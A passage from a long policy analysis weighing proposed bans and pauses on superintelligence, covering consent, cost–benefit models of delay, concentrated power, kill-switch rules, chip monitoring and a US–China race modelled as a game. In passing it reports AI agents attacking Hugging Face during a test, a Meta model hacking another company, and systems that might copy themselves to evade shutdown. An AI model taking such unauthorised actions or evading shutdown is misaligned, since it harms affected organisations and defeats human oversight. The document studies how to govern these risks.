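But the companies mostly stopped after something had gone wrong, and each decided for itself when it was safe to resume. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest training run. The completed pauses lasted weeks, whereas Scher and colleagues think learning to control superintelligence could take decades. The evidence suggests that a company will stop briefly to fix a known fault, but gives little reason to expect one to stay below superintelligence for years while its competitors approach it.

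The pauses also suggest that a law might meet less resistance than the sponsors' language about "oligarchs" implies. Some executives have said they would slow down if everyone else did, and a statute could require their domestic competitors to slow down too, though it might not work against foreign ones.

### A permanent ban or a conditional one

The premises concern what people know now, so they support a ban only until somebody can control a superintelligence. The case for a permanent ban needs a further premise, such as that control is impossible or that people would be worse off even with a superintelligence they controlled. The mathematical argument against containment doesn't establish that control is impossible, and the sponsors have concentrated on describing current dangers.

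Sanders has proposed both kinds of limits. His data center moratorium would last until Congress passes an AI law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

| Proposal | What would end it | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence | No stated condition | Congress, by changing the law |
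| Sanders–Casar pause | A working regulator with safety rules | The new department |
| Data center moratorium | A later AI law that expressly ends it | Congress |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public buy-in | Not specified |

Many people who accept the premises support only a conditional ban. Russell, who signed the Statement, told Hardin that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. This covers the Statement's first condition but omits the second, public buy-in. In Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre allows that people may one day choose to build a form of AGI that they can control. Even Sobel, arguing for his bill, cites the view of Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, that the best plan is not to build superintelligence *yet*.

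There is still a good practical argument for a permanent ban. A conditional ban needs somebody to decide when the condition has been met, and a president who wanted to encourage superintelligence, as Trump does, could appoint officials who would quickly find that it was safe. A permanent ban would be much harder to lift this way because it would stay in force until Congress voted to repeal it.

The disadvantage is that Congress might do nothing even after scientists had solved the problem, and everyone would lose whatever benefits a safe superintelligence could bring. Developers would also have less reason to work on controlling a superintelligence if success would not entitle them to build one. Congress could avoid much of this by keeping the ban in place by default but guaranteeing a prompt vote on lifting it if an independent scientific body reported that the control problem was solved.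 It has guaranteed similar votes on trade agreements.

A solution would be difficult to define. Bengio wants scientists to learn how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through the system's own goals or malicious use. Very few useful tools meet that standard, and a general-purpose machine probably never will. A lower standard, such as a risk below that of a nuclear power station, would require estimating the risk from a machine that doesn't exist.

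If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that tests on weaker systems can't show whether people could control a stronger one, no experiment could meet the condition for lifting a ban without breaking it. Scientists would need a theory of how such systems work that they could trust before first trying to build one. A conditional ban could then last for many decades, and the harder control proves to be, the less the ban would differ in practice from a permanent one.

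Miotti makes a stronger claim, that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". This would be true if companies spent the extra years as they would have spent the original ones, or if no research could ever make superintelligence controllable. But if researchers could use the time to learn how to control it, slowing down would reduce the risk. A better argument for a ban is that slowing down might not reduce the risk enough.

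A strict licensing system could have much the same effect as a conditional ban. If an office refused every application to build a superintelligence until the applicant proved that people could control it, nobody could legally build one. Someone who accepts all four premises could therefore support this kind of licensing instead of the Sanders–Casar ban, but would have to reject any system that lets a developer go ahead without proof.

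### The argument from consent

Sanders also argues that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future", not a handful of technology companies. This argument might apply even if superintelligence were safe. Aguirre similarly complains that nobody developing these systems has asked humanity whether it agrees. The online essay *the perpetual technological cage* adds that, without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits.

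This argument appeals to an ordinary moral rule about consent. A surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate, even if the operation is likely to help. Superintelligence could transform work, politics and people's place in the world, and nobody would be able to opt out, so a company that builds it without asking is making a very large decision for everyone else.

Societies seldom ask the public's permission before somebody invents something. Nobody held a referendum on electricity or the internet, though both changed nearly everyone's life. Cars kill people who never agreed to let others drive. Governments usually allow a new technology and regulate it once they see what it does. Requiring everyone's consent in advance would let any small group block almost anything.

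Supporters can reply that people were able to regulate cars after seeing them on the road, but might not be able to regulate a superintelligence. This is a good reply, but it makes the consent argument depend partly on the argument about loss of control. If people could switch a superintelligence off whenever they liked, they could withdraw their consent later, and there would be much less need to obtain it in advance. The consent argument would then rest on the worry that whoever owned the superintelligence could use it to make their own power permanent.

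In a democracy, elected representatives usually consent on everyone else's behalf. By that standard, a ban passed by Congress would have public consent, but so does the present policy of allowing development, since voters elected the president and Congress that chose it. However, few Americans probably chose a candidate because of superintelligence in 2024, and people in other countries had no vote.

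Polls provide more direct evidence, though they can't settle the matter. In a survey that Hardin reports, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports another poll in which a clear majority supported the American bill. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, concludes from the 5 percent figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His conclusion goes too far, because people can reject unregulated development and still want companies to compete under stricter rules.

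The 64 percent agreed to a conditional ban, one that would last until there was evidence of safety. If public consent is what matters, the law should also let the public change its mind. The Statement explicitly allows for this, but under the Sanders–Casar bill, if the public came to want superintelligence, it would have to wait for Congress to act.

Consent wouldn't be enough without safety, either. A majority of Americans could reasonably accept some risk to their own jobs in return for better medicine, but not a 10 percent chance of extinction on behalf of their children and several billion people in other countries. That is a good reason for the Statement to require scientific agreement as well as public support.

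## The arguments from lost benefits, concentrated power and better alternatives

Someone can accept that a superintelligence might escape human control and still oppose a law against building one. The ban might cause more deaths than it prevented, or leave a few people with too much power. Milder rules might also prevent more harm with fewer drawbacks.

### The cost of never building it

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. A superintelligence that people could control might find treatments that prevented many of these deaths, so each year without one could mean more deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to surgery that may kill the patient, for a condition that will be fatal if left untreated.

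Suppose people alive today have an average of L₀ years left without superintelligence and L₁ years with it, and that building it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Building it raises average life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\,L_1 > L_0, \quad \text{or} \quad x < 1 - \frac{L_0}{L_1}$$

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years and L₁ at 1,400. The second figure is how long people would live on average if their yearly risk of death stayed at about 0.07 percent, the risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. The break-even probability of catastrophe is then 97 percent. Multiplying L₁ by how many times better a year of life would be allows for greater wealth or better health.

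| Years left without superintelligence | Years left with it | Quality of each year afterwards | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | Same | 97% |
| 40 | 60 | Twice as good | 67% |
| 40 | 60 | Same | 33% |
| 40 | 45 | Same | 11% |
| 40 | 42 | Same | 5% |

The 97 percent figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. Nobody has shown that any treatment can stop human ageing. If superintelligence added only five years to the average life, a one-in-nine chance of extinction would cancel the benefit.

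People's interests also conflict in a way the average doesn't show. Suppose everyone would have 100 years left with superintelligence. Someone with 10 years left without it would break even at a 90 percent risk, but a child with 70 years left without it would break even at 30 percent. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to want an early launch than young and comfortable people.

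### The cost of waiting

Many supporters of a ban want it to last only until somebody knows how to control a superintelligence. For them, the choice is between launching now and launching later at a lower risk. Waiting is better if

$$s\,(1-p_{\text{later}}) > 1-p_{\text{now}}$$

where p is the probability of catastrophe at each date and s is the share of people alive today who would still be alive at the later one. This ignores the years people live while they wait, which are few compared with 1,400.

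Bostrom's model gives everyone a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, to match a life expectancy of 40 years. The actual death rate is lower because most people aren't old yet. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. His simplification makes a short wait look about three times as deadly as it would be. The table shows how far the risk would have to fall to make waiting worthwhile.

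| Risk if launched now | 5-year wait, current death rate | 10-year wait, current death rate | 10-year wait, Bostrom's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Below 6% | Below 3% | Never worthwhile |
| 20% | Below 17% | Below 14% | Never worthwhile |
| 50% | Below 48% | Below 46% | Below 36% |

At the current death rate, a ten-year ban would be worthwhile if it cut a 20 percent risk to 13 percent. Nobody knows whether ten years of research would reduce the risk that much. Still, the argument from lost benefits is much weaker against a ban of several years than against a permanent one.

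Bostrom mostly finds that people should wait less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely, because researchers would learn fastest by studying the real system. The American pause would probably come too early for this, and the British bill could forbid much of the work needed to get there. Bostrom's plan assumes a company could safely hold such a system while studying it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release.

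Bostrom's calculation also counts only people who are alive now. Someone born in 2100 loses nothing if superintelligence arrives in 2090 instead of 2030, so for future generations a delay is worthwhile if it lowers the overall risk of extinction at all. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that he has left out other important factors. A reply to readers on LessWrong, apparently also by him, adds that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier forum post, concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept a higher risk.

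In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not on its own imply any particular policy. He is right, because a government can't simply choose a launch date, and its attempt to delay a launch might fail or have worse effects than the delay itself.

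### Whether specialised AI could supply the benefits

Supporters of a ban reply that people can have much of the benefit without superintelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre as saying that "controllable AI tools" can bring scientific breakthroughs. Programs that predict protein shapes are some evidence for this, as they already save biologists a great deal of laboratory work. Even Mark Zuckerberg, who wants everyone to have superintelligence, writes in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (2026) that specialised models of cells and proteins from Biohub, a research organisation he co-founded, are helping scientists design new drugs.

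The evidence that such tools save lives is weaker. Finding a promising drug is only an early step, and about nine in ten candidates that enter human trials fail. Bostrom doubts that even systems close to AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then years to reach patients around the world. But treatments designed by a superintelligence would probably need trials too. A superintelligence might choose better candidates, so that fewer trials fail, though nobody can say how many fewer.

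Specialised AI could therefore provide a good part of the medical benefit over the next decade or two, when both kinds of AI would face many of the same delays. This won't satisfy someone who thinks only a superintelligence could cure ageing, but if specialised tools made large gains against ageing, there would be less reason to hurry. In Bostrom's example, age-related decline drops by 90 percent within five years, and people could then wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence with the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years at today's death rates.

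The reply also depends on the law leaving specialised AI alone. Evo 2, a genetics model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual formula, that took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the American pause's threshold. A successor trained with five times as much compute would exceed the threshold, whatever its purpose. In Britain, a drug company that let an AI system design better drug-finding models with little supervision might count as pursuing automated AI research. Under clause 7 of ControlAI's draft, the company couldn't defend itself by showing that this work was an adjunct to medical research.

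### Who would have power under a ban

Zuckerberg's essay, dated 10 August 2026, is mainly about concentrated power. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He reasons the same way about hacking and business, and concludes that people are safest when many of them have competing systems that check one another. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay came days after a Meta model hacked another company.

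Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* contrasts Zuckerberg's call to "distribute it widely" with the Sanders–Casar bill. If a ban applied to everyone and worked, nobody would have an advantage such as a superintelligent lawyer. Power could still concentrate among anyone exempt and the officials who approved weaker models. Companies with strong models would also benefit, because they could keep selling them during the American pause while newcomers couldn't train rivals above the threshold.

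The power to approve models also raises an objection based on liberty. Zuckerberg argues that people start with all their rights and should give up only what is necessary for the common good, so the state should have to justify each restriction. A licence reverses this by making the developer get permission first. A president could also use the new department to favour friendly companies or to block a model whose political answers he disliked. Congress could reduce this danger with fixed deadlines, written reasons and a right to appeal in court.

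Zuckerberg accepts restrictions that are "truly required", so his principle doesn't settle whether a ban on superintelligence is one of them. His alternative depends on defenders keeping up with attackers. This is plausible for software, since the same model can find a flaw and help to fix it, but much less plausible for biology, where one person might release a pathogen and everyone else would have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Zuckerberg concedes that there is little precedent for judging biological risks, and proposes to adjust if harmful examples emerge, which could be too late in a pandemic. Giving billions of people a system also wouldn't make it controllable if nobody could control the first copy.

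Unregulated development can also concentrate power, as Zuckerberg acknowledges in his essay for Meta. He writes that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity, and so could outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computers. He hopes several companies will reach this stage at about the same time and reserve most of their computing power for customers, but nothing would oblige them to.

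He also acknowledges that the heads of the leading AI companies have "extensive authority" over releases. Meta will let its independent directors approve the safety criteria for its models, but Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors. Meta promises a free version for everyone but would auction extra computing power, so richer customers could direct more superintelligence than poorer ones.

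Fear of concentrated power is a good reason to limit exemptions and officials' discretion, but a weaker reason to prefer no law, because a few executives would then make the decisions.

### Whether the bills exempt governments

A ban that exempted the state would be the worst kind for someone worried about concentrated power. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security could move AI work from companies to the military, making it less open and more focused on destructive uses, and raising the risk of an AI-assisted coup.

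ControlAI's British draft has no such exemption. Clause 11 applies the ban to the Crown, which includes government departments, and clause 16 does the same for the precursor rules. But the part on penalties, inspections and emergency directions has no matching clause. British courts presume that a statute doesn't bind the Crown unless it does so expressly or by necessary implication. A department could therefore argue that the ban applied to it but that inspectors had no right to enter its laboratory. Adding the same five-word clause to that part would remove the doubt.

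Even then, enforcement would be awkward because the home secretary, who is responsible for MI5, would decide whether to send inspectors into it. An independent inspectorate that reported to Parliament would be more credible.

It is less clear whether the American ban would apply to the government. The bill from Sanders and Casar would bar any "person or entity" from developing or deploying superintelligence, according to its one-page summary and the 23 September release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Neither document specifies whether the ban covers the armed forces or intelligence agencies. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court applied its usual presumption that "person" in a federal statute does not include the government. "Entity" might include a federal agency, depending on how the bill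 defines it. The sponsors could avoid this ambiguity by naming the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies in the ban.

A government could also acquire a dangerous system by seizing it. The British draft sets no limit on how long the state can keep forfeited weights for investigators, so the state might hold the only surviving copy for years.

### Rules that leave development going

Critics of a ban can also argue that Congress should start with less restrictive rules. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require developers to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down completely. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security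 could order a company to slow a model down, limit access to it, suspend it or turn it off, depending on the threat. Companies would have to report certain incidents and preserve the evidence, including model weights.

The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. At $2 an hour for each H100 chip, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, so the bill would cover fewer models than the Sanders–Casar pause. Oddly, the revenue test would exempt a company that sold nothing until it had built a superintelligence.

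Penalties could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so it could afford to defy an order for some time.

A shutdown duty would apply to systems like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were well below superintelligence. But OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that breach, and a company can't shut down a system in response to an attack it hasn't noticed. A shutdown might also fail against a system that had copied itself to other people's computers.

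Other rules would address different failures:

- **Audits.** Outside experts would check a company's security, monitoring and tests. They might have found the faulty test set-ups that gave Anthropic's and Meta's models access to real systems.
- **Liability.** Developers would pay for the harm their systems caused, so they would have a reason to prevent ordinary accidents that no legislator had thought of. This works badly for the largest disasters. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, and nobody could sue after extinction.
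- **Safety cases.** A developer would have to make a documented argument that its system was safe enough before training could continue past a set point. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the 1990s, following the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people.

| Rule | What it could catch that a ban on superintelligence would miss | What a ban could prevent that the rule might miss |
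|---|---|---|
| Shutdown duty | A weaker system that is already causing harm | A system that can evade shutdown |
| Audits | Careless testing and poor security | A careful company building something nobody can control |
| Liability | Fraud, accidents and other ordinary harm | A disaster too large to compensate |
| Safety cases | A dangerous system below the legal definition | A system approved on the basis of a mistaken argument |

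Safety cases come closest to replacing a ban because they put the burden of proof on the developer before the danger appears. They would also avoid the objection that the American definition is too broad, since a developer could continue working on a capable system by showing that it was safe. But a regulator would need the authority and confidence to reject a bad argument from a very rich company.

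Existing American policy is far weaker. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that Trump signed an executive order in June creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Zuckerberg also wants companies to share checkpoints during training, so officials can fix weaknesses in critical systems without delaying release. His proposal would give the government earlier warning but no power to stop a training run it thought was dangerous.

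Congress could pass several of these rules together with a ban. ControlAI supports both the Kill Switch Act and a ban on superintelligence, and the Sanders–Casar bill includes monitoring and approvals. The rules short of a ban are a good answer to the failures of 2026, all of which involved systems that people could still stop. But most of these rules respond to harm or depend on somebody noticing a fault, so they are a poor substitute for a ban if a single uncontrollable system could end civilisation.

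### The chips that a pause leaves behind

A pause could make the period after it more dangerous. Bostrom warns that if chips and training methods keep improving while developers are forbidden to use them for larger models, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ends. People would also miss the chance to learn from the models in between. In an extreme case, the pause might last until someone could run a dangerous model on a home computer.

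Suppose that each year the number of chips available for training doubles and training becomes three times as efficient. After a two-year pause, a developer could start a run with 36 times the effective computing power of the last one. Without a pause, companies would probably have trained several models in that time, and they might have learned from a serious fault in one before training the next.

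The stock of chips might grow more slowly than this, because companies would have less reason to buy hardware they couldn't use for training. But they would still need chips to run existing models for customers, and could later switch many of those chips to training. Suppliers' capacity reports under the British draft would show ministers how large a jump was possible, but would not limit it.

Sanders's data center moratorium would restrict the hardware more directly. If it kept the number of chips constant, the increase after two years would be 9-fold, all from better methods, instead of 36-fold. Limiting improvements in methods too would mean restricting research, which is harder to police and raises the free speech problems of censoring scientific papers.

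A permanent ban avoids a sudden jump in capability only while it lasts. If Congress repealed it after ten years, or someone broke it, the chips and methods accumulated by then would be available to use. A larger stock of chips would also give inspectors less time to react, since an illegal training run that once took months might take days.

Congress could reduce the danger by deciding in advance how a pause would end. The department could raise the compute threshold threefold at a time and require safety tests before each further increase. A developer would then need four increases to use all of the 36-fold gain, and the department could stop after any of them.

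## Rival countries and an international ban

The most common objection to a national ban is that another country would build superintelligence first. If American companies stopped, Chinese ones would carry on, and the United States would give up its lead without making anyone safer. Even committed supporters of a ban accept much of this argument. Scher and colleagues estimate that if American companies paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If China stopped too but other countries didn't, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Superintelligence itself could take longer, since it requires more than matching the current leaders, but a ban in one country would not protect anyone permanently.

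### The race as a two-player game

Suppose that two countries each choose whether to race or stop. If both stop, each gets 0. A country that builds a superintelligence it can control gains W, and its rival loses the same amount. If the winner can't control the system, which has a probability of p, both countries lose C. Racing alone is better than stopping together if

$$(1-p)\,W > p\,C, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{W}{W+C}$$

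In the table, W is 10, C is 100, and each country has an even chance of winning if both race. The numbers are invented, but they show how the game changes with the risk.

| Choices | 5% risk of losing control | 20% risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 each | 0 each |
| One races, the other stops | 4.5 for the racer, −14.5 for the other | −12 for the racer, −28 for the other |
| Both race | −5 each | −20 each |

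At a 5 percent risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get −5, although both would be better off if both stopped. A promise to stop would do little, because each side would gain by breaking it. An agreement would need penalties large enough to cancel that gain.

At a 20 percent risk, the situation becomes an assurance game. A country that expects its rival to stop prefers to stop too, because winning a race alone would now leave it worse off. But if it expects its rival to race, it still prefers to race, because racing gives it −20 and stopping gives it −28. Both countries can therefore end up racing, even though neither wants to, because neither trusts the other.

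With these payoffs, the game changes when the risk is about 9 percent. People who worry about China winning usually assume that the winner would control the system, while people who want a ban usually assume that it probably wouldn't. Much of the argument about the race is therefore the earlier argument about control.

The risk also determines how much trust an agreement needs. If the risk is 20 percent, a country should stop if it is more than 40 percent sure that its rival will. At 10 percent, it would need to be 90 percent sure, which probably requires very good inspections. At 5 percent, no amount of trust is enough without penalties.

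The United States and China may estimate the risk from superintelligence differently, and each government acts on its own estimate. If the United States puts the risk at 20 percent and China puts it at 5 percent, China will race to build superintelligence, and the United States will race because it expects China to. Persuading both governments of the danger could matter as much as verifying that they comply with a ban.

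The model leaves out some factors that favour an agreement. It assumes the risk is the same whether one country races or two do, but developers under pressure from a rival would probably do less safety work. It also omits the option of slowing down, which a country with a lead could do and still stay ahead.

### What the bills do about other countries

Both bills would ban superintelligence at home immediately, whether or not other countries agreed, and would then direct the government to seek a worldwide ban.

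According to their early September summary, Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to pursue "international agreements, allied coordination, and policies such as export controls" against superintelligence anywhere in the world. Congress can declare such a policy, but it can't force a president to negotiate, and Trump opposes international regulation of AI. A formal treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting.

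Export controls partly answer the race objection by making it harder for a rival to race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is probably many years behind in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, China might struggle to overtake the United States quickly during an American pause, though Chinese companies can rent chips abroad and train models more efficiently. But Beijing may see the controls as an attempt to win the race, which would make it less willing to stop. Trump gives another reason to doubt the controls in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), saying that if America won't sell chips to the Chinese, they will "make them themselves".

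ControlAI's May draft of the British bill has more detailed duties. Clause 32 would require the home secretary to seek an agreement that includes inspections, enforcement and measures to induce other countries to join. The home secretary would also have to host or co-host a ministerial meeting on the risks in each half of the year, and report annually to Parliament on progress. The first report would have to set out the government's negotiating aims.

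A government could comply with all of this and achieve very little. The draft only requires ministers to seek an agreement and to engage with the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Ministers could satisfy the clause by meeting friendly governments twice a year, and they would decide whether to involve China.

The draft does at least prepare for the possibility that somebody abroad builds a superintelligence. Within six months of royal assent, the home secretary would need a plan covering the armed forces, the intelligence services and the continuity of government. Officials would have to rehearse it every six months.

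The race objection also applies differently to Britain, where a ban would be more likely to shift research to an ally than to give China the lead. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its American owner could move the work to California. This makes a ban less dangerous for Britain, but also less useful unless the United States does something similar.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's technical governance team published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Scher and colleagues try to answer the race objection by making every country stop at once. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, which could later admit other powers. Either country could veto any decision. A technical body would run the inspections and could change the limits for up to 30 days in an emergency, after which keeping the change would require the council's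 approval.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would rarely have to apply this definition, because the coalition would presume that anyone who trained a model above the compute limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. This would avoid most of the difficulty of measuring whether an AI meets the definition, but the coalition would also treat some harmless projects as attempts at superintelligence.

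| Amount of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10^24 | Forbidden |
| More than 10^23 on a model that already exists | Forbidden |

The cap of 10^24 is a tenth of the threshold for the American pause and a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the computation the cap allows, so even a lower-cost developer would have to stop training new models of that size. The genetics model Evo 2 took about twice the limit, so a successor would need one of the exemptions that the technical body could grant for medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests.

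The draft restricts fine-tuning less than the American pause does. A company could adapt Llama 3.1 405B to legal documents without asking for permission, because training on 10 million tokens would take about a 400th of the computation that requires monitoring.

#### Finding and watching the chips

Anyone whose chips together had more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Governments would use sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence and informants to look for existing chips. Inspectors would need constant physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report what a chip was doing.

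The limit on cluster size helps enforce the limit on training. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to do 10^22 operations and about five years to do 10^24. Somebody could cheat on a small scale with an unmonitored cluster, but couldn't train a frontier model on one quickly enough to be useful. Linking many small clusters over the internet would not get around the rule, because the draft counts chips that work together as one cluster.

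The draft is weaker against a country that openly breaks the ban than against one that cheats in secret. It leaves existing data centers in place so that people can keep using current models. A country that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could do 10^26 operations, a hundred times the cap, in about 29 days, so other governments would have less than a month to react. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories might extend this warning time to a decade or more, but judge that the cost would be too high.

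#### Restricting research

The chip limit would also stop working if training kept getting more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, officials would have to cut the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three to provide the same protection. They would then have to monitor ordinary computers. Efficiency can also jump suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training seven times more efficient by itself.

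The draft therefore restricts research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade the inspections. To enforce this, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could also notice a forbidden technique if someone tried to use it in a monitored training run.

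The research limits are the least convincing part of the plan. A government can count chips, but it can't detect when a mathematician has a new idea, and a state that wanted to cheat could give its best researchers other job titles. Yet Scher and colleagues recognise that the plan fails in a few years without these limits.

#### Catching and punishing cheats

American and Chinese agencies would each gather their own evidence, so neither country would have to trust the other's evidence. The council could also order a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. But Article III of the draft requires the council to approve these inspections and to make active decisions by consensus. Read on its own, the article would let either country block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that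 treaty's council votes to stop it.

Enforcement would start with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions, and could escalate to whatever would "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, which could include sabotage or military force. Such threats might work against a small country but would be much less credible against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. An agreement between the two would therefore depend mainly on each still wanting the other to stop. It would be stable if each preferred to stop as long as the other did (an assurance game), but fragile if each preferred to continue whatever the other did (a prisoner's dilemma).

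Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign soon. They note that the plan would give up the American lead and might expose company secrets, and that a repressive government could misuse the monitoring. They propose that governments start by exchanging information and add limits as political support grows. The restrictions might then last for decades.

### Limiting the speed of self-improvement

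Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a narrower limit, on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. Under such a limit, developers could keep training stronger models, so each country would give up much less by agreeing. The aim would be to slow progress enough for people to test each generation of AI before it builds the next.

A speed limit would forbid less than MIRI's cap, but would probably be harder for a foreign government to check. Inspectors would need to read research records and decide how much of the work the AI had done, and those records are among a company's most valuable secrets. Companies may accept independent evaluators from their own country, but giving Chinese officials the same access would be a far larger step.

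The two proposals would also divide the burdens differently between the United States and China. A speed limit might preserve the American lead, which would make it more acceptable to the US government and less acceptable to China's. MIRI's cap gives up that lead, so the reverse is true. Neither proposal would necessarily solve the problem of a country suddenly leaving the agreement, since one with the means to automate its research could start whenever it liked.

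### What earlier agreements could check

Nuclear agreements are the closest precedent for the chip controls. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties, and international inspectors track their uranium and plutonium. A country can't make a bomb without one of these materials, and producing them requires large plants. Advanced chips are similar in that AI developers need large numbers of them and only a few factories make them. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of these chips, is not a party to the NPT but accepts inspections under a separate arrangement, which Scher and colleagues suggest copying.

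The comparison between AI chips and weapons-grade uranium weakens once the chips leave the factory. Companies all over the world use the chips for ordinary business, and a given chip becomes three times as useful each year as algorithms improve. Trained weights are also easy to copy. The NPT's record is good by the standards of arms control, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after withdrawing. Inspectors also missed Iraq's secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. The world has survived those failures, but it might not survive even one failure of an agreement on superintelligence.

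Countries can still disagree about whether a numerical limit has been followed. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty did not come into force until 1990, largely because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from seismic readings. Officials enforcing a compute cap could have similar disputes over estimates of how much compute was used to train a model.

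Biological weapons are a better comparison for the research limits, but a discouraging one. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the whole class of weapon but has no inspectors. A small laboratory can do dangerous work, and much of its equipment can also be used to make vaccines. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets.

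The American decision to stop is more encouraging. President Richard Nixon ended the country's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty banned it, partly because his advisers thought the weapons were unreliable and of little military use. The two governments disagreed about the weapons' value, so the United States stopped while the Soviet Union cheated. Something similar could happen with AI if only one side believed that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable.

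People sometimes cite human cloning to show that the world can renounce a technology. Dozens of countries have banned reproductive cloning, and the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005, by 84 votes to 34. There is no credible report of a cloned baby, even though nobody inspects fertility clinics to enforce a global ban.

But few people have much reason to clone a human being, since it offers no military advantage and little profit, and experiments on animals suggest that most attempts would fail. Even a strong taboo doesn't stop everyone. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a court later sent him to prison. The harm was limited to a few children, and other scientists did not rush to copy him. Cloning is good evidence that scientists can restrain themselves when the rewards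 are small, but AI companies stand to gain a lot.

Unlike the limits on cloning, the agreement on blinding lasers banned something armies wanted, and did so before they had used it widely. It forbids countries from using or transferring the lasers but not from developing them. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent but want a much stricter rule for superintelligence, because it could be dangerous as soon as it existed.

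### Where the US–China talks stand

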